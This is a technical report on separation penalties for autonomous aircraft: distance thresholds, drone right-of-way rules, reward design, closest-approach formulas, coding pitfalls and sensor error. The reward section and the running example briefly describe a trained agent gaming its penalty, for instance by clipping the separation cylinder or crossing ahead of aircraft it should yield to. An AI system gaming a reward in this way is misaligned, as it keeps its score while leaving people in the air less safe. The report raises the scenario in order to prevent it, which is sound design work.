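# Minimum-separation penalties for autonomous aircraft: computing closest approach and preventing gamed avoidance

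## What counts as too close, and what is a separation penalty?

A minimum-separation penalty lowers the score of an aircraft's control software whenever the aircraft comes too close to another one. Some designers use the penalty to train a program by trial and error in a simulator. Others use it to tune hand-written avoidance logic, keeping the settings that lose the fewest points. Both groups must first define "too close" in feet or metres. Aviation has several definitions in use or under discussion, and the largest distance is about 600 times the smallest.

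The ownship is the aircraft whose decisions the software computes. An intruder is any other aircraft that the ownship may come too close to, even if that aircraft is exactly where its flight plan puts it. An intruder may or may not have its own avoidance equipment.

### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Aircraft have no single safety distance because several systems keep them apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the work into three layers. The first is planning, or strategic separation, which includes the design of airspace and routes and conventions such as assigning odd altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even altitudes to westbound ones. The second is tactical separation, which happens during flight. An air traffic controller gives instructions or, around an airfield without a control tower, pilots watch for each other visually and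 stay clear. The third is collision avoidance, which is most active in the final minute before an impending collision and works independently of earlier failures.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for that last minute. It warns the pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb, descend or level off. Katz and colleagues put the present rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at roughly one in 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic of more than 75 million hours a year, that is one collision every eight or nine years. Traffic has grown eightfold since 1970 while the collision rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold, which they credit to better air traffic control, training and procedures along with TCAS.

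Each layer needs its own distance. A controller needs enough distance to notice a problem, speak to a pilot and wait for the aircraft to turn. A collision avoidance system that reacted at the controller's distances would give alerts far too often. TCAS already produces many nuisance alerts in the busy airspace around airports, where pilots often pass each other safely by eye, and pilots who hear too many of them may stop trusting the system. An overly large threshold can therefore reduce safety too, and a designer who reuses one of these distances in a penalty needs to know which layer it came from.

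### The distances in use

| Threshold | Horizontal | Vertical | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled traffic, en route | 5 nautical miles (9,260 m) | 1,000 ft (305 m) | Tactical separation by controllers |
| Controlled traffic near busy airports | 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) | 1,000 ft (305 m) | Tactical separation by controllers |
| Well clear, large drones | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | Staying far enough away that collision avoidance is not needed |
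| Well clear, small drone and crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) | The same, for small drones |
| Near mid-air collision (NMAC) | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) | Stand-in for a collision in safety studies |
| Smallest proposed NMAC for two small drones | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (4.6 m) | The same, for small airframes |

*Time of Closest Approach in Three-Dimensional Airspace* (Muñoz and Narkawicz, 2010) describes the separation minimum in the first row as typical. US controllers may reduce the horizontal minimum to 3 nautical miles where the radar is close enough to fix positions more precisely. Two aircraft have a loss of separation when both their horizontal and vertical distances are below the minimum. A conflict is a loss of separation predicted to occur within a chosen look-ahead time, typically a few minutes for controlled traffic.

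"Well clear" originally had no numerical definition. Pilots were expected to judge a sensible distance for themselves, but a computer needs numbers. RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for avionics, therefore defined it for large drones in its standard DO-365 as 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, with a time test to catch fast traffic from further out. The small-drone figures of 2,000 ft and 250 ft are the best available but still provisional. They came from simulated encounters in which neither aircraft tried to avoid the other. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a project outline from a university alliance that does drone research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists what such simulations leave out: whether the distances satisfy right-of-way rules, whether remote pilots can work with them, whether the drone's sensors reach far enough,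 and how crewed pilots react to a drone at that range.

Every row has two numbers because the forbidden region around an aircraft is a cylinder. With the en-route minimum, it is about 30 times wider than it is high. No single radius would work for a simpler, spherical region because, as Muñoz and Narkawicz point out, 1,000 ft of vertical separation may be safe where 1,000 ft of horizontal separation is not. Two aircraft at the same height and 4 nautical miles (more than 24,000 ft) apart have lost separation under the 5-mile rule. Two others, one 1,200 ft directly above the other, are legally separated at a twentieth of that distance. A penalty based on straight-line distance in three dimensions would rank the second pair as worse than the first.

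The history of the equipment also supports this shape. The forerunners of TCAS in the 1970s relied on transponders, the radio units that reply to a radar or to another aircraft. These systems calculated range from the delay of the reply and read altitude from its contents, so their designers wrote a separate test for each.

### Why a near miss stands in for a collision

Most safety studies count NMACs, although the real concern is collisions. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues give two reasons in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a large simulation produces too few for sound statistics. Simulators also tend to treat each aircraft as a moving point, and two points almost never coincide, so a collision has no natural definition. NMACs happen more often and can be defined with only two distances.

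The figures have less scientific basis than their wide use suggests. In 1968, an official study group defined a near miss as anything under 500 ft, without distinguishing horizontal from vertical distance. Another author used 250 ft in 1970, and a simulation study soon afterwards tried values from about 300 to 1,500 ft. The present cylinder dates from December 1983, when a safety study of TCAS by Lebron and colleagues set the limits at 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the closest point. People who worked on TCAS at the time told Weinert and colleagues that aircraft size was a main consideration and the coarse rounding of altimeter readings a minor one. Weinert and colleagues' literature review found no technical justification for the five-to-one ratio between the two dimensions. The FAA still uses the older definition of 500 ft in any direction for incident reports.

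The aviation community has traditionally assumed at least ten NMACs for every collision, and a 2010 analysis by Kochenderfer and colleagues, which used wireframe models of real aircraft, found collisions to be rarer still. Using NMACs as a stand-in for collisions therefore overstates the number of collisions, which is the safer error. But a pass at 490 ft and a pass at 20 ft each count as one NMAC, so the ten-to-one ratio holds only for a typical mix of closer and wider passes. An avoidance system changes that mix. If it mostly removed the passes at 490 ft, the NMAC count would fall considerably, but the number of collisions would hardly change.

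Small drones strain the definition further, because two aircraft with 10-ft wingspans can pass 400 ft apart with little danger. In 2020 Weinert and colleagues looked for the smallest cylinder that would keep the old assumption of at most about one collision in ten near misses, for drones up to 25 ft in wingspan and 12 ft in height. They drew miss distances and airframe sizes at random and counted a collision when the airframes would have overlapped both horizontally and vertically. Three candidates came through:

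- 50 ft by 15 ft, adequate if small drones make up most of the traffic or if all sizes are equally common
- 50 ft by 20 ft, which also covers traffic in which the larger drones dominate
- 75 ft by 15 ft, which covers the same case by widening the cylinder

The 50 ft is two 25-ft wingspans side by side. Experts chose the ten per cent by judging what people would accept, and a stricter figure would require a larger cylinder. In about 300,000 simulated encounters between drones, designed to be close and flown without avoidance, 76.8% came within the traditional 500 ft by 100 ft and 9.1% within 50 ft by 15 ft. An agent penalised at the traditional boundary would have had to manoeuvre in about three encounters out of four, mostly to prevent passes that would have stayed outside the smaller cylinder.

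### What US rules ask of drones in late 2026

The law also specifies which aircraft must give way, which a separation cylinder does not. Under the current rule for small drones, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone must yield to all other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of one "unless well clear". The rule also forbids flying so close as to create a collision hazard, but it gives no distance for either duty. The burden falls on the drone partly because pilots of crewed aircraft can do little to avoid it. FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye* warns that helicopter pilots find it very hard to spot a drone in time, even when they know one is near.

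The same set of rules, Part 107, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, though the FAA can waive this (eCFR, *§ 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver*). Autonomous flight over any useful distance depends on such permission. Operators who want to fly beyond visual line of sight must get a waiver or an exemption and show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

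A general rule, Part 108, is meant to replace this case-by-case system. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025. The final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still there at the start of December. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the statutory deadline as 7 December. The proposal is not yet law, but it is probably a good guide to the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior Transportation Department official said in July that the final rule would closely follow what was already public.

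Under the proposal, drones would fly at or below 400 ft above the ground. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that they would carry technology to detect and avoid cooperating aircraft automatically, and that operators would use approved data services to help keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. Drones would have to yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its satellite-derived position by radio, using a system called ADS-B.

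Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position are the contentious case. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the proposal for comment in January, explains that drones would normally have right of way over them. The exceptions are the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), aircraft taking off or landing, and flight over the most densely populated areas. In Class B and C airspace and over those dense areas, drones would also have to detect these aircraft. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal dealt with right of way, and many objected that pilots cannot in practice yield to a drone they can barely see.

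A penalty based on distance alone treats both aircraft alike, even when one must yield to the other. A drone could avoid the penalty while crossing just ahead of an aircraft to which it should have yielded. Under the proposal, whether the drone must yield would depend on whether the other aircraft has a working transmitter.

### Rewards, penalties and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, tries out actions in a simulator and receives a number after each one. That number is the reward, and a penalty is a negative part of it. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation: turn left when the intruder is here and moving like this, otherwise hold course. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a flight goes up. A minimal reward for an aircraft might have two lines:

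- −10 for each second within 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically of an intruder
- −1 for each second spent manoeuvring

Suppose that holding course would put the ownship inside the cylinder for eight seconds, for a penalty of 80, while a six-second turn would keep it outside, for a penalty of 6. Training will favour the turn. Now suppose that the straight path only clips the edge of the cylinder for one second and that avoiding it takes twelve seconds of turning. The penalty is 10 for holding course and 12 for turning, so the trained policy flies through the cylinder. That may be reasonable, but it follows from the ratio between the two per-second penalties, and a designer who chose them separately might not expect it.

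Most training schemes also discount the future. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so that the quantity to maximise is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With steps of one second and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that lies thirty seconds ahead counts as 7.4 today. With γ = 0.9 it counts as 0.4, which is less than the cost of a single second of turning. Training with the lower factor therefore favours putting the turn off, although both lines of the reward are exactly as before.

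Neither line mentions a collision. A rising reward shows that the policy is getting better at the two lines, and to learn whether flight has become safer engineers need a measure from outside the reward. The usual one is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = NMACs with the avoidance system ÷ NMACs in the same encounters without it

Studies may count collisions instead of NMACs. A risk ratio of 1 means the system doesn't change the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. Weinert and colleagues report that ACAS sXu, an avoidance system for small drones from the family meant to succeed TCAS, cut the likelihood of a small-drone near miss by at least 95%, which is a risk ratio of 0.05 or less.

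The risk ratio is a net figure that combines the NMACs a system fails to prevent with those it causes. Suppose 1,000 encounters produce 100 NMACs without a system and 12 with it, for a risk ratio of 0.12. The system might have failed to resolve 9 of the 12 and caused the other 3, for instance by making the ownship climb into the path of an intruder that would otherwise have passed safely above it. An NMAC or collision that happens only because of the avoidance manoeuvre is called an induced collision. A system with 2 unresolved and 10 induced cases would have the same risk ratio, but most people would feel quite differently about flying with it.

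### One encounter

For example, suppose the ownship is at the origin of a flat map and the intruder is at the same height. The intruder's position relative to the ownship is p = (3000, 1000) m, and its relative velocity is v = (−100, −20) m/s. The initial range is √(3000² + 1000²) ≈ 3,162 m, or about 1.7 nautical miles. Ten seconds later, the relative position is (2000, 800) m and the range is about 2,154 m.

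Whether the aircraft are too close at the start depends on which row of the table applies. They are at the same altitude, so only the horizontal figure matters. They have already lost separation under either of the controllers' minimums. By distance alone, they are still well clear under the large-drone standard, with nearly 2 km to spare, and they are about twenty times the NMAC distance apart. But they are closing at roughly 100 m per second, so their current distance is a poor guide to the danger. We also need to know how close they will pass if neither turns, how many points an agent should lose for a pass at that distance, and what the agent will do to avoid losing them, since some ways of keeping the points may not make the flight any safer.

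## How is closest approach computed from position and velocity?

If both aircraft hold their speed and direction, their relative position p and relative velocity v determine when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. These are the time to closest approach (t*), in seconds, and the miss distance (d*). Most mistakes in computing them arise when the aircraft barely move relative to each other, have already passed each other, or will do so only after the period of interest.

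### The derivation

After t seconds the relative position is p + vt, and the distance between the aircraft is the length of that vector. The square of the distance is easier to handle because it has no square root:

d(t)² = |p + vt|² = |v|²t² + 2(p·v)t + |p|²

The dot product p·v multiplies the matching components of the two vectors and adds the results. It is negative while the aircraft are getting closer and positive while they are moving apart. Since a distance can't be negative, the distance and its square are smallest at the same moment.

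Plotted against time, d(t)² is a parabola that opens upwards. Its slope is zero at the bottom:

2|v|²t + 2(p·v) = 0

t* = −(p·v) / |v|²

d* = |p + vt*|

The second derivative is 2|v|², which is positive whenever there is relative motion, so this point is the only minimum. Campos and Marques show in *On the Minimum Separation Between Any Pair of Flight Paths* that the separation between aircraft on curved paths can have several local minima. The miss distance is then the smallest of them.

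At closest approach, the line between the aircraft is at right angles to the relative velocity. Campos and Marques explain why: at any other angle, part of the relative motion would still be closing the gap or already widening it, so the aircraft would be closer slightly later or slightly earlier. The right angle lets us use Pythagoras' theorem at every other moment too:

d(t)² = |v|²(t − t*)² + d*²

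One short side of the triangle is the distance along the relative track to the point of closest approach, and the other is the miss distance. There is also a formula for d* that doesn't need t*. It uses the two-dimensional cross product:

d* = |vₓp_y − v_ypₓ| / |v|

Without the absolute value, the sign shows on which side the intruder will pass, which can help in choosing the direction of a turn.

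### The running encounter

For p = (3000, 1000) m and v = (−100, −20) m/s, the calculation goes as follows:

- p·v = 3000 × (−100) + 1000 × (−20) = −320,000
- |v|² = 100² + 20² = 10,400, so the relative speed |v| is about 102 m/s
- t* = 320,000 / 10,400 ≈ 30.8 s
- p + vt* ≈ (−77, 385) m
- d* ≈ 392 m, or about 1,290 ft

The cross product gives the same miss distance: |(−100)(1000) − (−20)(3000)| / 102 = 40,000 / 102 ≈ 392 m.

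The identity also gives the times at which the intruder enters and leaves a circle of radius R around the ownship. Setting d(t) equal to R and solving for t gives

t = t* ± √(R² − d*²) / |v|

For the large-drone well-clear distance of 4,000 ft (1,219 m), the second term is 11.3 s, so the intruder enters the circle after about 19.4 s and leaves it after about 42.1 s.

| Radius | Enters | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
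| 4,000 ft (1,219 m), well clear for large drones | 19.4 s | 42.1 s |
| 2,000 ft (610 m), well clear for small drones | 26.2 s | 35.3 s |
| 500 ft (152 m), NMAC | never | never |

For the NMAC radius, R² − d*² is negative and has no real square root, so the intruder never enters that circle, missing it by 240 m. The pass therefore violates both well-clear distances but is not a near mid-air collision.

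### Cases that code gets wrong

Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed have no relative velocity, so the formula for t* divides zero by zero. Many numerical libraries return "not a number" for this division, which makes d* "not a number" as well. Any test of whether such a value is below a threshold is false, so a program that raises an alert only when d* is below the threshold would not raise one even if the aircraft were 50 m apart. The distance between the aircraft is constant, so the correct d* is |p|. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a separate branch that sets t* to 0 and d* to the current distance.

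Another solution is to add a very small number to |v|². *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.00001 when calculating risks for training a small drone to fly among moving obstacles. The formula then gives t* = 0 when the velocity is zero, as it should. At 102 m/s the addition changes t* by about one part in a billion. But programmers often rescale positions and velocities before giving them to a neural network, and a constant that is harmless in metres may then cause a noticeable error. If one unit of distance stood for 10 km, |v|² in the running encounter would be only 0.000104. The same constant would then reduce t* from 30.8 to 28.1 s, and the computed miss distance would be 479 m instead of 392 m.

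Even when it doesn't cause a division by zero, a tiny relative velocity makes the computed miss distance very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose two aircraft are 1,000 m apart on nearly identical courses and closing directly at 0.1 m/s. The formula correctly gives a miss distance of zero, but the aircraft won't reach it for 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. A slight error in the measured velocity could make the drift appear sideways, and d* would jump to 1,000 m. Neither figure is much use for the next minute. If the program looks only 60 seconds ahead, the smallest distance is between 994 and 1,000 m in both cases.

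A negative t* means that the closest approach is in the past. The aircraft are moving apart, so the smallest distance from now on is the current distance. Sixty seconds after the start of the running encounter, the intruder is about 3 km away on the other side and t* is −29.2 s, but the formula for d* still gives 392 m. A program that used only d* would treat this harmless, receding aircraft as a threat for as long as it stayed in sensor range, and a penalty based on d* would continue to apply after the pass was over.

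Mixing sign conventions can make an approaching aircraft look like a receding one. In this report, v is the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, subtract the intruder's velocity from the ownship's, so their formula for t* has no minus sign. Either convention works, but mixing them gives t* = −30.8 s for the running encounter. Code that correctly replaces negative times with zero would then report a smallest distance of 3,162 m and find no conflict. Code without that safeguard would still report 392 m, so a test that checked only the distance would miss the error.

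### Looking only a limited time ahead

Avoidance software usually has a look-ahead time T, so that it doesn't react to conflicts in the distant future. It should not ignore an intruder just because t* is greater than T, since an intruder enters the forbidden circle before it reaches its closest point and may do so within the look-ahead time.

Dietrich and colleagues give the exact condition for horizontal motion. They assume constant velocities and perfect knowledge of where the aircraft are and how they move. The intruder comes within a distance R during the next T seconds if and only if one of these holds:

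- t* ≤ 0 and |p| ≤ R: the aircraft are diverging or at their closest point, and are already too close.
- 0 < t* ≤ T and d* ≤ R: the closest approach falls within the look-ahead time and is too close.
- t* > T and |p + vT| ≤ R: the closest approach comes later, but the aircraft will already be too close at time T.

One calculation covers all three cases. It sets t* to 0 if t* is negative and to T if t* is greater than T, then compares the distance at that time with R. Muñoz and Narkawicz published this test for horizontal conflicts in 2010, with a proof they checked in PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

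With a look-ahead time of 25 s, the running encounter falls under the third case. After 25 s the relative position is (500, 500) m and the distance is 707 m, well inside the 4,000-ft circle. A program that ignored every t* above 25 s would find no conflict yet. In this encounter it would always react 11.3 s later than a correct program, because the intruder takes that long to get from the edge of the circle to its closest point.

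Rahman and colleagues avoid the delay by comparing T with the entry time instead of t*. Code that does this must also check that the exit time is not negative. Otherwise an intruder that crossed the circle ten minutes ago would count as a conflict, because its entry time is negative and therefore less than T.

### The link to velocity obstacles

The calculation so far tests one pair of velocities, but choosing a manoeuvre requires knowing which of the ownship's possible velocities would be safe. The velocity obstacle is the set of ownship velocities that would lead to a collision, or to a separation smaller than a radius the designer chooses, if both aircraft then flew straight.

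To construct it, draw a circle of radius R around the ownship and two lines from the intruder that just touch the circle. These lines form a cone. If the relative velocity points into the cone, the intruder will enter the circle at some time. The angle between the centre line of the cone and each edge is arcsin(R/|p|), and the relative velocity makes an angle of arcsin(d*/|p|) with the centre line when the aircraft are approaching. In the running encounter:

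- the 4,000-ft cone extends 22.7° to each side
- the NMAC cone extends 2.8° to each side
- the relative velocity points 7.1° away from the centre line

So it is inside the well-clear cone and outside the NMAC cone, in agreement with the miss distance.

A change in the ownship's velocity changes the relative velocity by the same amount in the opposite direction. The smallest change that would move the relative velocity to the edge of the well-clear cone is 102 × sin(22.7° − 7.1°), or about 27 m/s. Ten seconds later, the cone is wider because the intruder is closer, and the smallest change rises to about 41 m/s. Both figures assume the ownship can change its velocity instantly.

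Dietrich and colleagues prove that, without a time limit, this cone test is equivalent to a test on t* and d*. If the aircraft are not already too close, the ownship's velocity lies in the velocity obstacle exactly when t* > 0 and d* ≤ R. With a look-ahead time T, the three-case condition above describes the corresponding velocity obstacle, which excludes velocities that would bring the aircraft too close only after T.

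Earlier work had linked the velocity obstacle to d* alone. That condition also admits a second cone, in the opposite direction, containing aircraft that are moving apart. Dietrich and colleagues tested the effect on an encounter between two surface craft on parallel courses, drawing 10,000 combinations of slightly different positions and velocities. The condition on d* flagged 42.8% of them as collisions. Adding the condition on t* reduced this to 21.2%.

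### Three dimensions

The same formulas work with three-dimensional vectors, but they then give the smallest straight-line distance. The separation minimum is a cylinder, and an intruder can pass through a wide, flat cylinder but be outside it at the moment when the straight-line distance is smallest.

Suppose the intruder in the running encounter starts 100 m below the ownship and climbs at 10 m/s relative to it, with the same horizontal motion as before. The designer wants to keep the intruder outside the large-drone well-clear cylinder, which extends 1,219 m horizontally and 137 m vertically from the ownship. The intruder enters the cylinder through its side after 19.4 s and leaves through the top after 23.7 s. The straight-line distance is smallest later, after 30.6 s, when the intruder is 206 m above the ownship. It is outside the cylinder by then, so a program that checked only this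 moment would miss the violation.

Muñoz and Narkawicz solve this with a different measure of distance, the cylindrical norm. For a horizontal distance h, a height difference z and separation minimums D and H, it is

max(h/D, |z|/H)

A value below 1 means a loss of separation. The time of closest approach is then the moment when this value is smallest.

The squares of the two ratios are parabolas in time, and the norm follows whichever is higher. Its lowest point must be at the bottom of one parabola, at a point where they cross, or at the start or end of the look-ahead period. This leaves at most six times to check. For the climbing intruder and a look-ahead time of 60 s, they are:

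| Candidate | Time | h/D | \|z\|/H | Larger ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 s | 2.59 | 0.73 | 2.59 |
| Same height | 10 s | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Ratios equal | 21.5 s | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Smallest horizontal distance | 30.8 s | 0.32 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| End of look-ahead time | 60 s | 2.47 | 3.65 | 3.65 |

The ratios are equal again after 171 s, which is too late to matter. The smallest value is 0.84, at 21.5 s, so there is a conflict. Checking only the moment of smallest horizontal distance would also have missed the conflict, as the fourth row shows.

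Another method is to calculate when the horizontal distance is too small and when the vertical distance is too small, then check whether the two periods overlap. Here the horizontal period is 19.4 to 42.1 s and the vertical one is 0 to 23.7 s, so the violation lasts from 19.4 to 23.7 s. *DAIDALUS*, by Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, describes NASA software that uses this method to warn and guide remote pilots. The software finds the vertical period first and searches for a horizontal violation only within it. If the relative vertical speed is zero, the vertical period is either the whole look-ahead time or empty. The software also includes a time test for fast-closing traffic, which can start the horizontal period earlier than distance alone would.

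Karr and Vivona stress in *Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts* that the horizontal and vertical violations must happen at the same time for separation to be lost. If the intruder climbed at 20 m/s instead of 10, it would be more than 137 m above the ownship after 11.9 s, well before it came within 1,219 m horizontally. Its smallest vertical distance would be 0 and its smallest horizontal distance 392 m, both below their minimums, but the aircraft would never lose separation.

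The two methods detect the same conflicts but give different information. The cylindrical norm gives a single number for how deeply the intruder enters the cylinder, which Muñoz and Narkawicz suggest as a measure of the threat's severity. The overlap method gives the start and length of the violation. NASA also offers a three-dimensional conflict detection algorithm, CD3D, that is correct and complete, meaning it raises no false alarms and misses no conflicts as long as the aircraft fly as predicted.

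### The minimum within a time step

Most simulators move every aircraft forward by a fixed time step and record its new position. The smallest distance among these recorded positions is the simplest estimate of the miss distance, but it is usually too large because the real minimum falls between two steps. At 102 m/s, an intruder crosses the 1,000-ft diameter of the NMAC circle in about 3 s, so with a 5 s step it could fly straight through the ownship without being recorded inside the circle. For two airliners meeting head-on at 250 m/s each, the crossing takes only about 0.6 s.

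Even a one-second step can miss an NMAC, because an intruder that cuts across the edge of the circle spends less time inside it. At 102 m/s, a pass at 150 m is an NMAC for only about half a second, so the simulator would miss roughly half of such passes.

The error always makes flight look safer, since the recorded positions can't be closer than the true minimum. If a simulator recorded the example encounter at 5, 15, 25 and 35 s, the smallest recorded distance would be 583 m, about one and a half times the real one. Sikka, Gao and colleagues (2026) found errors of this size in *Neural Operator Learning for Collision-Aware Trajectory Planning of Spacecraft Swarms*, when planning routes for 1,000 spacecraft among more than 11,000 catalogued objects. Taking the smallest recorded distance overstated the true clearance by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, and the result changed with the length of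 the step. When they calculated the closest approach within each step, the result no longer depended on step length.

Fitzpatrick (2019), in *Determining the Closest Approaches between Two Piece-wise Linear Routes*, gives a version of the formula that needs only the relative positions at the start and end of a step, s and e:

k = s·(s − e) / |s − e|², limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here k is the fraction of the step that has passed at closest approach, and the relative position at that moment is s + k(e − s). For the step from 25 to 35 s in the running encounter, s = (500, 500) m and e = (−500, 300) m. This gives k = 0.577, or 5.8 s into the step, which matches the true closest approach at 30.8 s. The formula assumes straight motion within the step, so the step must still be short enough for a straight line to approximate a turn well.

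The same method works for planned routes with several straight legs. Fitzpatrick splits the legs so that both routes have waypoints at the same times, finds the minimum distance on each pair of legs and takes the smallest. The timing matters because routes can cross without the aircraft being close. In one of Fitzpatrick's examples, the paths intersect, but the objects reach the intersection at different times and never come closer than 0.30 units.

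Some planners don't use equal time steps. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes a method for air traffic control that divides the map into cells and calculates exactly when an aircraft's separation circle enters and leaves each one. Two aircraft are in conflict if their circles occupy the same cell at the same time.

### Pseudocode

The following code finds the horizontal closest approach and the period of any loss of separation for each intruder. It uses the overlap method, so one function can handle both horizontal distance and height.

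```
tiny = 0.0001                  # (0.01 m/s) squared

function closest(p, v, T):
    a = v·v
    if a < tiny: t = 0         # distance is almost constant
    else:        t = min(T, max(0, -(p·v) / a))
    return t, |p + v*t|

function too_close(p, v, R, T):
    a = v·v;  b = p·v;  c = p·p - R²
    if a < tiny:
        return [0, T] if c <= 0, otherwise none
    q = b² - a*c
    if q < 0: return none      # never within R
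    start = max(0, (-b - √q) / a)
    end   = min(T, (-b + √q) / a)
    return [start, end] if start <= end, otherwise none

for each intruder:
    p, v  = horizontal position, velocity (intruder - ownship)
    z, vz = height, vertical speed        (intruder - ownship)
    t, d  = closest(p, v, T)
    A     = too_close(p, v, D, T)
    B     = too_close(z, vz, H, T)
    loss  = overlap of A and B, or none
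    save intruder, t, d, loss

sort intruders by start of loss, those without one last
```

The value of `tiny` assumes units of metres and seconds. At relative speeds below 0.01 m/s, the relative position changes by less than 0.6 m in a minute, so it can be treated as constant. The same calculation can check a single simulation step if T is the length of the step and the relative velocity is the average during it.

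For the running encounter with T = 60 s and the large-drone distances, the code should return 30.8 s, 392 m and a loss from 19.4 to 42.1 s. Reversing the sign of v should give 0 s, 3,162 m and no loss. The climbing intruder should give a loss from 19.4 to 23.7 s.

The loop keeps a separate result for each intruder because the one that will pass closest may not be the most urgent. For example, an intruder that will pass 300 m away in 50 s may be less urgent than one that will pass 400 m away in 10 s. Mei and colleagues combine distance and time into a risk for each obstacle, then keep the largest risk in each direction around the drone.

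The number of comparisons depends on which aircraft the program is checking. Karr and Vivona note that checking a single aircraft, the ownship, takes one comparison per intruder, while a system that monitors all N aircraft in an area may need N(N − 1)/2. With 50 aircraft in the air, that is 49 comparisons for one ownship and 1,225 for a simulator that checks every pair.

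## When does the straight-line prediction mislead, and how do working systems allow for it?

The formulas for t* and d* are exact only if both aircraft hold their velocity and the position and velocity data are perfect. In practice, aircraft turn and sensors have errors. A position error changes d* by no more than its own size, whether closest approach is a minute or a second away. A velocity error matters more in longer predictions because the position error it causes grows every second until closest approach.

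### From velocity error to miss distance

Only part of a velocity error affects the miss distance. If the intruder in the running encounter is really closing 2 m/s faster along the relative track than the sensors indicate, closest approach comes after 30.2 s instead of 30.8 s, but the miss distance is still 392 m. An error across the relative track moves the pass sideways:

change in d* ≈ crosswise velocity error × t*

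A crosswise velocity error of 2 m/s shifts the miss distance by 2 × 30.8 ≈ 62 m, so the true miss distance would be about 331 or 454 m, depending on the direction of the error. Ten seconds before closest approach, the same error would shift it by only 20 m.

An error in one aircraft's speed usually also has a component across the relative track. When two equally fast aircraft cross at right angles, the relative track lies at 45° to both flight paths, so misjudging one aircraft's speed by 2 m/s gives a crosswise error of 1.4 m/s.

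The size of the error depends on the equipment. Rahman and colleagues describe ADS-L, a radio system through which drones in Europe would broadcast their position and velocity. It sorts velocity accuracy into classes, in which 95% of errors should stay within 10, 3 or 1 m/s. In the running example, a crosswise error of 10 m/s would put the true closest approach at either 84 or 697 m, depending on its direction. The first is a near mid-air collision, and the second is outside the well-clear distance for small drones.

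If the errors are random and independent, their effects combine as

σ_d ≈ √(σ_p² + (t*σ_v)²)

where σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of the crosswise relative position and velocity, and σ_d is that of the miss distance. For their simulations, Rahman and colleagues gave each aircraft standard deviations of 6.127 m and 0.204 m/s in each direction. For two such aircraft in the running encounter, σ_d would be about 12 m, so a prediction of 392 m would be quite dependable as long as nobody turned. They describe this noise as an accuracy of 30 m and 1 m/s at the 95% level. But the standard deviations correspond to about 15 m and 0.5 m/s, so equipment that only just met the stated limits would have errors twice as large.

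Errors in position and velocity also make conflict detection a matter of chance. Rahman and colleagues simulated drones with a separation minimum of 50 m and set the intruder to come within that distance exactly at the look-ahead time of 15 s. A single check detected the conflict in 46.6% of cases on average with position errors and 48.3% with velocity errors. The rate is below half because noise makes the intruder seem to arrive after the 15 s limit about half the time and sometimes makes it seem to stay more than 50 m away.

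Later checks usually detect a conflict that the first one missed, but a pass near the edge of the circle is harder to detect. For a true miss distance of 45 m and a 5 s look-ahead time, Rahman and colleagues calculated a 0.319% chance that every check before entry would fail. That chance fell to 0.089% with 6 s and 0.025% with 7 s. These figures treat each check as an independent trial. If the position error stayed the same, repeated checks would not help, and the chance of missing the conflict would be about 28% with the noise above. Real errors can persist. Katz and colleagues note that errors in the direction TCAS estimates from transponder signals are correlated over time.

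### Turns and slow closure

A turn can make a straight-line prediction wrong even when the measurements are perfect. A steady sideways acceleration a moves an aircraft about ½at² from its straight path, so the error grows with the square of time. An aircraft banked at only 6° accelerates sideways at about 1 m/s². That moves it 12.5 m in 5 s, 50 m in 10 s and about 470 m in 30.8 s, which is more than the 392 m miss distance predicted in the running encounter. If the acceleration acted across the relative track, a turn one way would reduce the miss distance to about 80 m, and the same turn the other way would increase it to about 830 m.

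Karr and Vivona use the flight plan to allow for planned turns, and they surround each aircraft's predicted path with limits on how far it may stray to the side, above or below, and ahead or behind. The sideways limits widen during a turn and narrow afterwards. Shortly before a planned descent, the lower limit drops in case the pilot starts early, but the upper one stays close to the path so that traffic flying level above doesn't set off a false alarm. Their program reports a conflict if the aircraft could lose separation anywhere within these limits. It avoids missed alerts only while the aircraft stay inside the limits, and it isn't designed to cover a pilot who unexpectedly begins a new manoeuvre.

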